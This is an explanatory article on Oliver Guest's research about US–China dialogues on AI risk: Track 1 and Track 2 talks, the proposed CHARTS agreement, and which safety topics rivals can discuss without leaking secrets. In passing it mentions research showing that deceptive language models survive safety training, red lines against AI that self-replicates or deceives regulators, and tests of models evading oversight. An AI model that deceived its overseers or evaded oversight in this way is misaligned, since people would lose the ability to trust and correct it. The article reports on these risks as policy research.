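# Oliver Guest on US–China dialogue about AI risks

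## Oliver Guest's work and the record of US–China talks on AI

Oliver Guest is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. He writes about how the United States and China can talk to each other about the dangers of advanced AI, such as its use by terrorists or a loss of human control over it. The two countries lead the world in building AI and compete hard over it, and their governments have seldom met to discuss these dangers. Scientists, former officials and think-tank researchers have done so more often. Much of Guest's work is about making those unofficial meetings useful without giving away secrets.

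Oliver Guest is on the International Strategy team at IAPS, where he covers China's international engagement and technology policy, according to his staff profile (IAPS, *Oliver Guest*). He studied modern languages at Cambridge, then took a master's in security studies at Germany's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy, specialising in emerging technologies. He is also an affiliate of the Safe AI Forum, which has ties to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. He therefore has close knowledge of such meetings but is not a fully impartial judge of their value.

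Guest has published on the subject since 2023, almost always with co-authors, so the views in these writings belong to the group. The work covers how to run an unofficial dialogue, which topics participants can discuss without leaking sensitive information, which Chinese institutions could serve as counterparts to other countries' government-backed AI safety institutes, and the obstacles to these efforts. The question of counterparts changed in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was launched. Guest has commented only briefly in public on the one official meeting of the Biden years and on US export controls.

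### Three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments, such as the meeting of American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. Track 1.5 talks are unofficial, but some government officials take part in a private capacity, as in the cybersecurity meetings that the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing began in 2009. Track 2 talks, which Guest writes as "track II", include only private citizens, such as scientists and former officials.

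The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Two of its American participants, the former officials Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, explain its purpose in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast they recorded alongside a United Nations conference. Edelman argues that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies. Outsiders, he says, can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap, and governments can use as much or as little of the result as they like while keeping "total deniability." He thinks a Track 2 meeting has to offer better ideas than an official one, since it can never claim better access. Hass describes the progress as jagged, with rounds in which nothing seems to move and then a sudden jump.

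Both men have worked on the series for years, and neither names a government decision that it changed. The podcast is more useful for learning how such a dialogue is run than for judging whether it is effective.

Other dialogues have joined this one. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes of "a growing number of Track II Dialogues" but doesn't say how many. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and takes part in the Brookings series on the Chinese side. She also complains that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to deal with each other directly, so more dialogues need not mean more contact overall.

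### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The official record starts in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Six months later, delegations from the two countries met in Geneva for what both sides presented as an opening exchange of views.

Keaten (2024), in *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*, described the two sides' plans on the eve of the meeting. The Americans planned to explain how they were handling the risks at home, through voluntary commitments from the leading companies and required safety tests of AI products. China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides would discuss the technology's risks and its global governance. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy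 for critical and emerging technologies, led the American team.

In Geneva, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which adds that the department does not usually negotiate the technical side of AI governance. The science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the state planning commission took part in a supporting role.

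The talks produced no joint statement, joint project or set of rules, and each government put out its own account. Keaten and Chan report in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the White House called the discussions "candid and constructive" and said its envoys had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others. The White House did not elaborate, but Geopolitechs takes the phrase to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. Beijing said its representatives had rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure" on Chinese AI.

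Those restrictions were mostly export controls, which are government limits on selling technology abroad. The relevant ones are mainly US limits on selling China advanced chips, which developers need to train AI models, and the equipment for making such chips.

The two governments also disagreed about who should write the world's rules for AI. China wanted the United Nations at the centre, but the United States would not endorse that. Geopolitechs notes that the United States preferred to speak of building "global consensus" and avoided firmer words such as "rules" and "standards".

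Most later assessments of the meeting are negative. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, blames a mismatch between the delegations. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. In the Brookings podcast, Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames the preparation, saying the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve.

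Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies judged the talks more favourably in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), written a week after the meeting. He pointed out that neither government had expected tangible results, and that mid-level officials had at least set a precedent at a tense time. Geopolitechs also describes the meeting as one for "setting up the table". In its account, China valued the talks as a way to support the whole relationship, much as it had valued earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

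The two governments wanted the meeting for different purposes, which was a deeper problem than who attended. Changing the personnel alone would not have solved it, but agreeing on an agenda beforehand might have helped, which is the lesson Hass draws. "Technicians against diplomats" is probably too simple a description of the meeting, since the two leaders of the American team came from the White House and the State Department, and China's technical ministries were also represented.

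### One sentence on nuclear weapons, then silence

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together.

It is uncertain how much the Geneva talks contributed to this understanding. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, describes it as a product of the May talks. But the United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and according to Harjani's RSIS commentary, a State Department official publicly urged China to match it in the same month as the Geneva meeting, so the leaders might have reached the understanding without the talks. It is also only a statement of principle. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua, has proposed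 adding detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks, and extending it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia.

Official talks on AI risk stopped after Lima. Harjani had warned that a Trump administration might suspend them. Many people expected Donald Trump to revive the talks when he returned to office in 2025, according to Geopolitechs, but his administration showed little enthusiasm, and the two governments bargained over chips and computing power instead. They agreed to try again two years after Geneva.

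### The agreement of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that he and Xi had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at first. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but said in the same answer that it was hard to put them up "when we are competing with each other". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more definite, describing a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal gangs.

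Since 2024, new American models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, had found software security flaws that human experts had missed for decades, and Bessent was warning banks to prepare for attacks. China had also begun to take extreme risks more seriously. Singer cited the Shanghai AI Lab, which had built its own tests for these risks and got results that an Anthropic co-founder described as similar to his company's. He concluded that a narrow conversation about extreme risks, which had been impossible in Geneva, was now possible, but he ruled out any deal that traded chips for safety.

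Chinese scholars were open to talks but attached conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views AI Safety in China summarises, favoured exchanges on incident reports and methods of testing models, but insisted that China would not join a framework that the United States alone had defined. Xiao thought a broad agreement was unrealistic and wanted to start with narrow issues where the two countries' interests clearly overlap.

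Bessent had suggested that talks might begin within four to eight weeks, but they did not. In early September, Xiao said that more than two years had passed without an official conversation, and she criticized her own government for not saying publicly what it wanted from the new talks.

### September to December 2026

The delay ended in September, after some doubt about whether the talks would take place. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, described plans for talks led by Bessent that month, but also noted a press report that they would not happen. The report urged the two governments to discuss slowing development of the most advanced systems. On 8 September, Bessent had already dismissed a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

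China was also setting terms. The same report cites a post in which the state broadcaster, CCTV, asked that genuine security threats be distinguished from technological competition and demanded that Washington first show that any rules would bind American companies.

The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a larger trade negotiation. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, opposite Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the AI portion a single sentence. The format was very different from Geneva's. Economic officials had taken over from the diplomats and the National Security Council, and AI was discussed alongside tariffs.

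During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments went further. They agreed to a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting by November, and to a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence, while the White House calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology. The channel has drawn comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it.

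Both sides then described what they wanted from the November round. On 2 October, 玉渊谭天, a Chinese state-media account on social media that had spoken to people close to the Chinese negotiators, listed three subjects in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What will China and the US talk about in November's AI dialogue?"). The first was a shared grading of risks, beginning with what counts as a "major" one. The second was a set of rules for reporting incidents, covering which events to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report. The third was a wider setting for the discussion, in which China would participate fully and more countries would be heard.

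Bessent gave the American version in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, in addition to the alert channel.

The two lists overlap on incident reporting, which is more common ground than the delegations had in Geneva. However, a week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. Until these details are settled, one government could still mistake the other's technical accident for an attack, which the channel is meant to prevent.

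The gap on wider participation looks much as it did in 2024. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The mood was still warm, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a brief hug and an hour of talks that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

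As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the November round. A week later, Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should cover next, with a caption that still listed the meeting as due that month. None of these accounts describes the round itself. The dialogue and the incident channel therefore remain agreements between the two leaders, without published working rules. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

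## How to run an unofficial dialogue

Before Guest wrote about dialogues, he studied the agreements they might lead to. In a solo-authored 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, he examined how likely the United States and China were to agree on rules for safe AI development, and what would make agreement more likely. He believed such an agreement would do good, but mostly set that question aside.

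He called the agreement CHARTS, short for "Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards". Members would forbid training runs (the computing jobs that produce AI models) that were likely to create a powerful "misaligned" system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Regulators would judge the danger by proxies such as the size of the run. Inspectors and mechanisms built into chips would check compliance, and members would cooperate to keep AI chips from countries outside the agreement.

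Guest thought governments would reject such costly rules until they were much more afraid of AI. He called this turning point a "risk awareness moment", after which a group is so concerned about extreme risks that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The group might be policy elites, the general public or the staff of leading AI companies. Unlike the more common "warning shot", the term doesn't specify what causes the alarm or whether opinion shifts suddenly or slowly. Guest thought there was about a 90% chance that CHARTS would need such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and about a 60% chance that it would need one among the public in at least one of them. One alarmed country might be enough, because it could offer incentives for the other to join.

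### Forty per cent and four years

In his forecast, Guest assumed that elites and the public in both countries had already had their risk awareness moments, and that at least ten people were working full time to promote the agreement. He gave a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would then informally agree on what they wanted, and a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would follow, for a combined chance of about 40%. By "serious" he meant talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first. He estimated both numbers by weighing the considerations himself, because he searched for data on how often countries conclude the agreements they propose and found none.

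He had more to go on for how long an agreement would take. He started from five "reference classes", or groups of comparable past cases, and gave each a weight:

| Past agreements | Weight | Average time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
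| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is about 4.5 years. Guest lowered it to four, with a range of two to eight, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry. Without the safeguards agreements, the average would be about 3.3 years. The figure for those agreements runs from a country's entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the day its safeguards came into force, whereas the other four figures end at signature. Guest acknowledged that some agreements appear in more than one class. Four years is a sensible rough guess, but the data cannot support a more precise estimate.

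Guest did not estimate how likely the risk awareness moments were, or how much time there would be between them and a possible catastrophe. He therefore had no overall estimate of the chance of getting an agreement in time.

Of the preparatory steps, Guest most favoured monitoring compute, the processing power that developers use to train AI. Engineers could design chips that let a developer prove what it had trained, and cloud companies could be required to check who their customers were. He thought CHARTS and some other plausible agreements would be unenforceable without such tools. Researchers could start work on them before any risk awareness moment. He ranked dialogue lower, though he thought it worthwhile to build a consensus on misalignment among technical experts in different countries. His quick guess was that this deserved the equivalent of half to one full-time person in a field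 of about a hundred.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have since proposed a similar agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research. But a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) argues that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, and recommends that the two countries advance safety separately and in parallel.

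Guest was also about 70% confident that a risk awareness moment among American policy elites would bring one in China within a year. In September 2026, American AI companies pushed for a global agreement to slow development, but the idea "did not go over well in China", according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). This suggests that a warning from a rival's leading companies may not be very persuasive, though it does not refute Guest's prediction, which was about policy elites.

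### The meeting the authors had in mind

In October 2023, Guest turned to dialogue with *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which advises people who organise, fund or chair such meetings. He and his co-authors hoped that participants would come to understand the dangers better and influence their own institutions, and that the meetings would help lead to agreements between countries.

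Their advice is for Track 2 dialogues that focus on catastrophic risks from misalignment, because a meeting about every harm from AI would cover each one only superficially. The participants come from American and Chinese institutions, and most have a technical background. None represents a government, though the authors expected the Chinese participants to have closer official ties and perhaps less freedom to speak.

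There was little research on meetings of this kind, so the authors combined three sources. The first was past events, mainly the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear arms control from 1957. They also used the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. The second source was the literature on Track 2 diplomacy, mostly two practitioners' handbooks. The third was their own judgement, though they admitted to having "limited experience with safety dialogues in particular".

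### Advice for organisers

Pugwash took a lot of money from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, whom critics considered biased towards communism, and it seems to have lost credibility in the United States as a result. Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided the conferences for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend funders without strong ties to a political party or a reputation as hawks or doves towards the other country. Choosing such funders may not prevent all accusations of bias, since some groups shunned Pugwash because they thought it too anti-communist.

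The authors want participants to investigate a problem together instead of negotiating. A facilitator can ask open questions, restate a view before answering it and start with points of agreement. Technical questions help because they more often have a right answer. At Asilomar, scientists discussed how to engineer organisms that could not survive outside a laboratory, and the main organiser, Paul Berg, thought these sessions kept them engaged in the rest of the conference. But focusing on technical questions means putting aside very important political disagreements, so organisers still need to leave some room for policy. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly proposes a US–China dialogue in which each side explains how it assesses and reduces specific risks, without bargaining.

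Participants also need to know how little power some of their counterparts have. Otherwise, a researcher who argues for caution may look dishonest when their company does the opposite.

The authors recommend the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This lets people speak more freely but makes them somewhat less accountable. The authors were undecided about whether to publish participants' names. Withholding names protects participants from political attack but also denies them credit for working on safety, so one compromise is to name only some of them. Asilomar's organizers invited journalists, which Berg believed had kept the public from seeing it as a "secretive meeting".

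Recent dialogues have handled publicity differently. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that two people involved in a 2024 dialogue in Thailand on military AI asked reporters to publish nothing until it was over, to "protect the process". The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the delegates to talks in Beijing on the digital economy, including AI, and their recommendations, although the talks were off the record.

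According to the 2023 advice, a joint public statement of this kind, or "readout", can show each country that experts in the other are worried too. This matters because each may avoid safety measures in the belief that the other will not match them. A readout can also lead directly to policy, as when the US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from Asilomar's summary statement. But it attracts less attention if the participants are anonymous, and the prospect of one may make them more guarded. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who joined several Track 2 discussions in China in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people are more candid partly because they need not reach a consensus "that would become public". Organisers may have to choose between a frank conversation and a useful document, or write the document only after participants have seen how the conversation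 went.

The authors favour inviting people from other countries, so that the meeting feels less like a contest between two rivals. But agreement is harder with more parties, and the guest list can easily lean towards the American side. Apart from the United States and China, the ten countries that produced the most AI research were all clear American allies except India. Organisers could invite more people from neutral countries or from China's partners, but they might have less of the relevant expertise.

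The authors suggest holding the dialogue in a country on good terms with both governments, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Visas also matter, since visa problems kept some scientists away from Pugwash.

They also recommended a glossary of technical terms in both languages, and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published one in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that by comparing definitions "we could begin to map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge."

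### Two ways a dialogue can backfire

The authors feared that warning people about dangerous AI would make them want to build it. Any argument that AI could cause a catastrophe implies that AI could be extremely powerful, and some listeners remember only the power. The authors and people they knew had repeatedly seen others respond to warnings by wanting their own group to build such systems faster. This evidence is anecdotal, but the mechanism is plausible, especially for participants who build AI for a living. Facilitators can counter this by keeping the discussion on safety and spending little time on military uses, which encourage people to think about winning.

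The other fear was that participants would lose influence at home. Observers might accuse them of consorting with an adversary, and officials might think they were conducting foreign policy without permission. Several people associated with Pugwash suffered in this way. The authors recommend explaining that rivals have often talked to reduce shared dangers, stating that all participants speak only for themselves, and inviting both hawks and doves. They concede that a mixed guest list does less to reassure outsiders if the names are secret. (They also worried about leaks of technical insights, which Guest examined more closely in later work.)

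Some Americans now protect themselves by stressing that they argue for the American side. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), the last a colleague of Guest's at IAPS, describe a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss the loss of human control over AI. They write that they "made the American case" and that others will build the frameworks if Americans stay away. This is probably a better defence in Washington than neutrality, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2023 advice that a dialogue should favour neither country.

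### How far the old cases carry over

Pugwash is the most important precedent, and historians give it some credit for the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that it is decades old and that few Chinese scientists took part, although they think the Soviet Union of that time may be a better guide to today's China than Mao's China is. Asilomar is a weaker match. By their count, 86 of its 139 participants came from American institutions and only five from the Soviet Union, so it offers little evidence about dialogue between rivals. Guest and colleagues also found their cases through an informal search and didn't compare successful meetings with failed ones, so they cannot show that Pugwash's busy social programme explains its success.

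Pugwash was influential largely because its participants had influence of their own. *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations* notes that many of them advised governments or held high office before or after taking part, so their insights reached policymakers quickly. AI scientists may lack such access, and governments have less control over AI than over nuclear weapons. In the Brookings podcast, Edelman points out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, was invented by the private sector with a lot of help from universities. An AI dialogue may therefore have to persuade companies as well as officials, and Pugwash offers no model for persuading companies.

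The handbooks are mostly about violent conflicts, often between groups within one country. Their advice on listening, working groups and neutral venues probably applies to dialogues about AI too, because it is about how people behave in meetings. The handbooks are less useful on how a dialogue's conclusions would reach an AI laboratory or a government ministry.

### Have the dialogues influenced governments?

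The strongest claim concerns the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Brookings (2025) says participants in its dialogue with Tsinghua had agreed on the principle. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who takes part in dialogues on military AI, told NPR that the statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". Both accounts come from participants, and Washington was also publicly pressing China to commit. The dialogues may well have helped China to agree, but "only possible" is too strong. The subject was also military, and the 2023 advice was for organisers to play down such subjects.

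The dialogues closest to the authors' design are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Guest has ties to. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) describes the dialogues' Beijing statement, which set "red lines" against AI systems that copy themselves without permission or deceive regulators. The statement is good evidence that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on specific dangers, though such agreement is still short of government action.

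Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, gives better evidence of influence, though her example is not about AI. China cut off military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran told NPR that her side used Track 2 meetings to try out ideas for resuming the talks, then took those ideas into official negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks in 2023. Beran is about to lead an organisation that runs such dialogues, so she has an interest in their reputation, but she describes a specific use and result.

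Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who also takes part in these dialogues, told NPR that they need some government support on both sides and cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Beran's example meets that condition, because the White House already wanted to resume the military talks and used the unofficial meetings to work out how.

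## What can be discussed without leaking sensitive information

In their 2023 report on dialogues, Guest and colleagues proposed that participants discuss a plan in which a national regulator licenses large training runs. To get a licence, a company would have to protect its model against theft and let outsiders test it for dangerous abilities before release. Governments would also track who owned large clusters of AI chips, so the regulator would know to inspect any organisation that had many chips but had never applied for a licence.

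That report covered leaks in only a few pages. It argued that a dialogue would add little to the spread of technical secrets, because a researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it, and one who thinks sharing is wrong will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too. But it acknowledged that institutions might refuse to send people if they feared leaks.

Guest returned to the fear of leaks in *Topics for track IIs*, published on 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, and written with Zoe Williams, then acting co-director of IAPS. Guest and Williams (2024) list subjects that are worth discussing and unlikely to give secrets away. They argue that even people who put secrecy first would have plenty to talk about, without claiming that leaks are likely.

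### Two kinds of leak

One danger is proliferation, which Guest and Williams use to mean the spread of information about how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. A model that writes sophisticated code is dual-use because it can help both ordinary programmers and hackers. An engineer at a meeting could contribute to proliferation by explaining a safety technique that also makes models more useful. A rival might then build better weapons or compete more strongly in the economy. Accidents could also become more likely, because the race would be closer and more developers, some of them careless, would know how to build powerful systems.

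The other danger is unintended capabilities disclosure, which means revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's offensive or dual-use AI is. A participant might do this on purpose to build trust, or by accident while describing the research a company is paying for. Even talk about safety can be revealing, because if someone mentions that a developer has started testing for a particular dangerous skill, or has suddenly tightened its precautions, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its models have become more powerful.

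A rival could use such information without learning how to build anything. If it knew that AI gave another country strong cyber defences, it could invest in better attacks or compete in some other way. If it knew that the AI running a power grid was easy to fool, it could attack the grid. It might also act more boldly once it was less uncertain about what it faced. Governments sometimes reveal their capabilities deliberately, for example to support arms control, and Guest and Williams do not count those cases as leaks.

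### Would disclosure speed up the race?

Disclosure might also make developers race harder and neglect safety. Guest and Williams say it is unclear whether this would happen, partly because two formal models of technology races give different results.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *E* if a rival's AI works, where *E* is the enmity between teams.

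"Racing to the Precipice" calculates the risk of disaster when teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), when they know only their own, and when they know everyone's. For two teams with maximum enmity (*E* = 1) and μ = 2, the risks are zero, 33% and 42%, respectively. The risk is highest with full knowledge in this case because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

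More disclosure can reduce the risk when enmity is low. If *E* and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 67% when teams know everyone's capability and 78% when they know only their own. Guest and Williams summarise the model as finding that more disclosure is more dangerous, without mentioning this exception.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use a similar model of two states but add luck. The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is:

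exp(*mk*ᵢ) / (exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ))

Here *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how much a small lead matters. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins about 62% of the time if *m* is 1, and more than 99% of the time if *m* is 10.

In this model, when capabilities are public knowledge, states compete less if they discover they are far apart but cut safety if they discover they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the plotted example, the switch occurs at *m* = 6.

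Cold War cases illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have slowed that race. But the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik spurred the Americans to speed up a satellite programme that was only a few months behind.

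A leak at a dialogue could correct an overestimate like the Air Force's, but it could also correct an underestimate and cause alarm. Guest and Williams guess that states overestimate their rivals more often, because security agencies tend to assume the worst. They also note that ChatGPT surprised many governments. A dialogue might even create an overestimate, if a participant hinted at an impressive secret project that nobody could check. Guest and Williams suggest debriefing participants afterwards to catch such mistakes.

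Neither model establishes what effect a leak at a dialogue would have. Both compare private knowledge with full public knowledge, whereas a careless remark gives one side only a fragment of what the other knows. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure, so organisers can't tell which result applies to AI. Guest and Williams add that developers may not act as coherently or calculatingly as the models assume. They conclude that national security is a much stronger reason to worry about disclosure than racing is, which seems right.

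### The seven themes

Guest and Williams apply much the same rule throughout their list. A discussion is unlikely to cause proliferation if nobody reveals unpublished technical details, and unlikely to cause unintended disclosure if nobody reveals unpublished information about what a country's AI can do. They group the topics into seven themes:

| Theme | A recommended topic | Where it becomes risky |
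|---|---|---|
| Governance by developers | Lessons from using safety practices, such as outside audits | Audit details that expose a model's design or training data |
| National governance | Whether one regulator or several should oversee AI | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| International governance | "Red lines" that no developer should cross | Evidence from experiments on unreleased models |
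| Non-proliferation to third countries | When researchers should hold back publication | How companies protect model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned |
| Detail about safety risks | How AI could come to pursue unintended goals | Safety problems seen in an unreleased model |
| Technical safety methods | How to keep AI systems safe when they interact | Methods that also make models more useful, or that reveal details of a particular system |
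| Model evaluations | How much access auditors need | Testing methods that could help developers build more capable AI |

Governance topics are the easiest to discuss safely. China has mostly relied on one national AI regulator and the United States on several, so each side has experience to share. The recommended practices for developers come from a survey of 51 experts, 98% of whom supported each of the five most popular measures. But the survey seems to have covered only Western experts, and its authors warned that abstract wording may have inflated the agreement. Participants in a dialogue could find out whether Chinese experts agree and what the measures would mean in practice.

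Even what participants choose to emphasize can leak information. If several of them stress the danger of AI-designed bioweapons, others may infer that they have seen new capabilities in that area. Guest and Williams therefore treat which risks are most urgent as a more sensitive topic than which risks need international action. In a live discussion of international action, people could easily slip into discussing urgency, so the chair would need to watch for this.

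The non-proliferation discussions the authors have in mind would cover joint efforts to keep dangerous AI from reckless or malicious actors in third countries, possibly through an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. They expect such discussions to reduce proliferation overall, even if a little information passes between the United States and China. They are unsure how much China wants this, and they leave aside US export controls on China.

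Published research gives participants plenty to discuss about the risks themselves. For example, researchers had shown that deceptive language models could remain deceptive after existing safety training. A group could discuss what this meant for developers without anyone describing an unreleased model.

Guest and Williams consider tests of weapons knowledge riskier to share than tests of a model's ability to evade oversight. They argue that testers often try to bring out the ability they are measuring, and that a rival would have more use for a weapon than for an AI it could not control. Sharing tests of evasion still carries some risk, because methods for measuring how well a model acts on its own could help people build better AI agents. A finding that applies only to very capable models would suggest that whoever shares it has one.

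### Human feedback and anomaly detection

Two technical methods illustrate the tests for proliferation and disclosure. In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. This makes the model easier to steer and so safer, but also more useful to anyone who wants it to follow instructions, including an army. New insights into the method therefore fail the proliferation test. The basic method is already public, so the concern is improvements that a company has kept private.

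Guest and Williams do not apply the disclosure test to human feedback, but the result would depend on what the speaker said. An engineer could explain the published method without revealing anything about their country's AI. But if they said how much feedback had improved an unreleased model, listeners would learn something about how good that model was.

Anomaly detection looks for signs that an AI system is behaving strangely, perhaps because an input is very unlike its training data. It mostly passes the proliferation test because it is a safeguard that does little to improve performance, and its false alarms may even slow a system down. It only partly passes the disclosure test. An engineer could safely describe a detector that works on many models, but describing one designed around an unreleased system might reveal details of that system.

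Guest and Williams recommend two other research areas that would do little to advance AI capabilities. One is how AI systems interact, which matters because even simple trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets. The other is how to stop AI from seeking money or influence it does not need. Guest and Williams are more cautious about sharing methods to prevent misuse, because the two governments disagree about what counts as misuse. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a filter for harmful content could also be used for censorship.

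### Costs the brief leaves unweighed

Guest and Williams do not say how much leakage a safety gain is worth, though they say they would like to see more analysis of this trade-off. The gap is significant because they expect some discussions to be more productive if participants can draw on unpublished evidence. An organiser who avoids all such evidence may lose the most useful part of the meeting.

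They also consider only leaks that come from the topics on the agenda, not espionage around the meeting, although they recognise that attending could make participants more vulnerable to it. A group could keep to the recommended topics and still lose secrets from a stolen laptop.

### How later studies compare

Rivals can sometimes share safety technology with little risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a Cold War example. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

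The authors rate four areas of AI safety work against four risks. Two of these risks divide up what Guest and Williams call proliferation: cooperation might advance AI everywhere, or it might help a rival catch up. The ratings are the authors' own judgements:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
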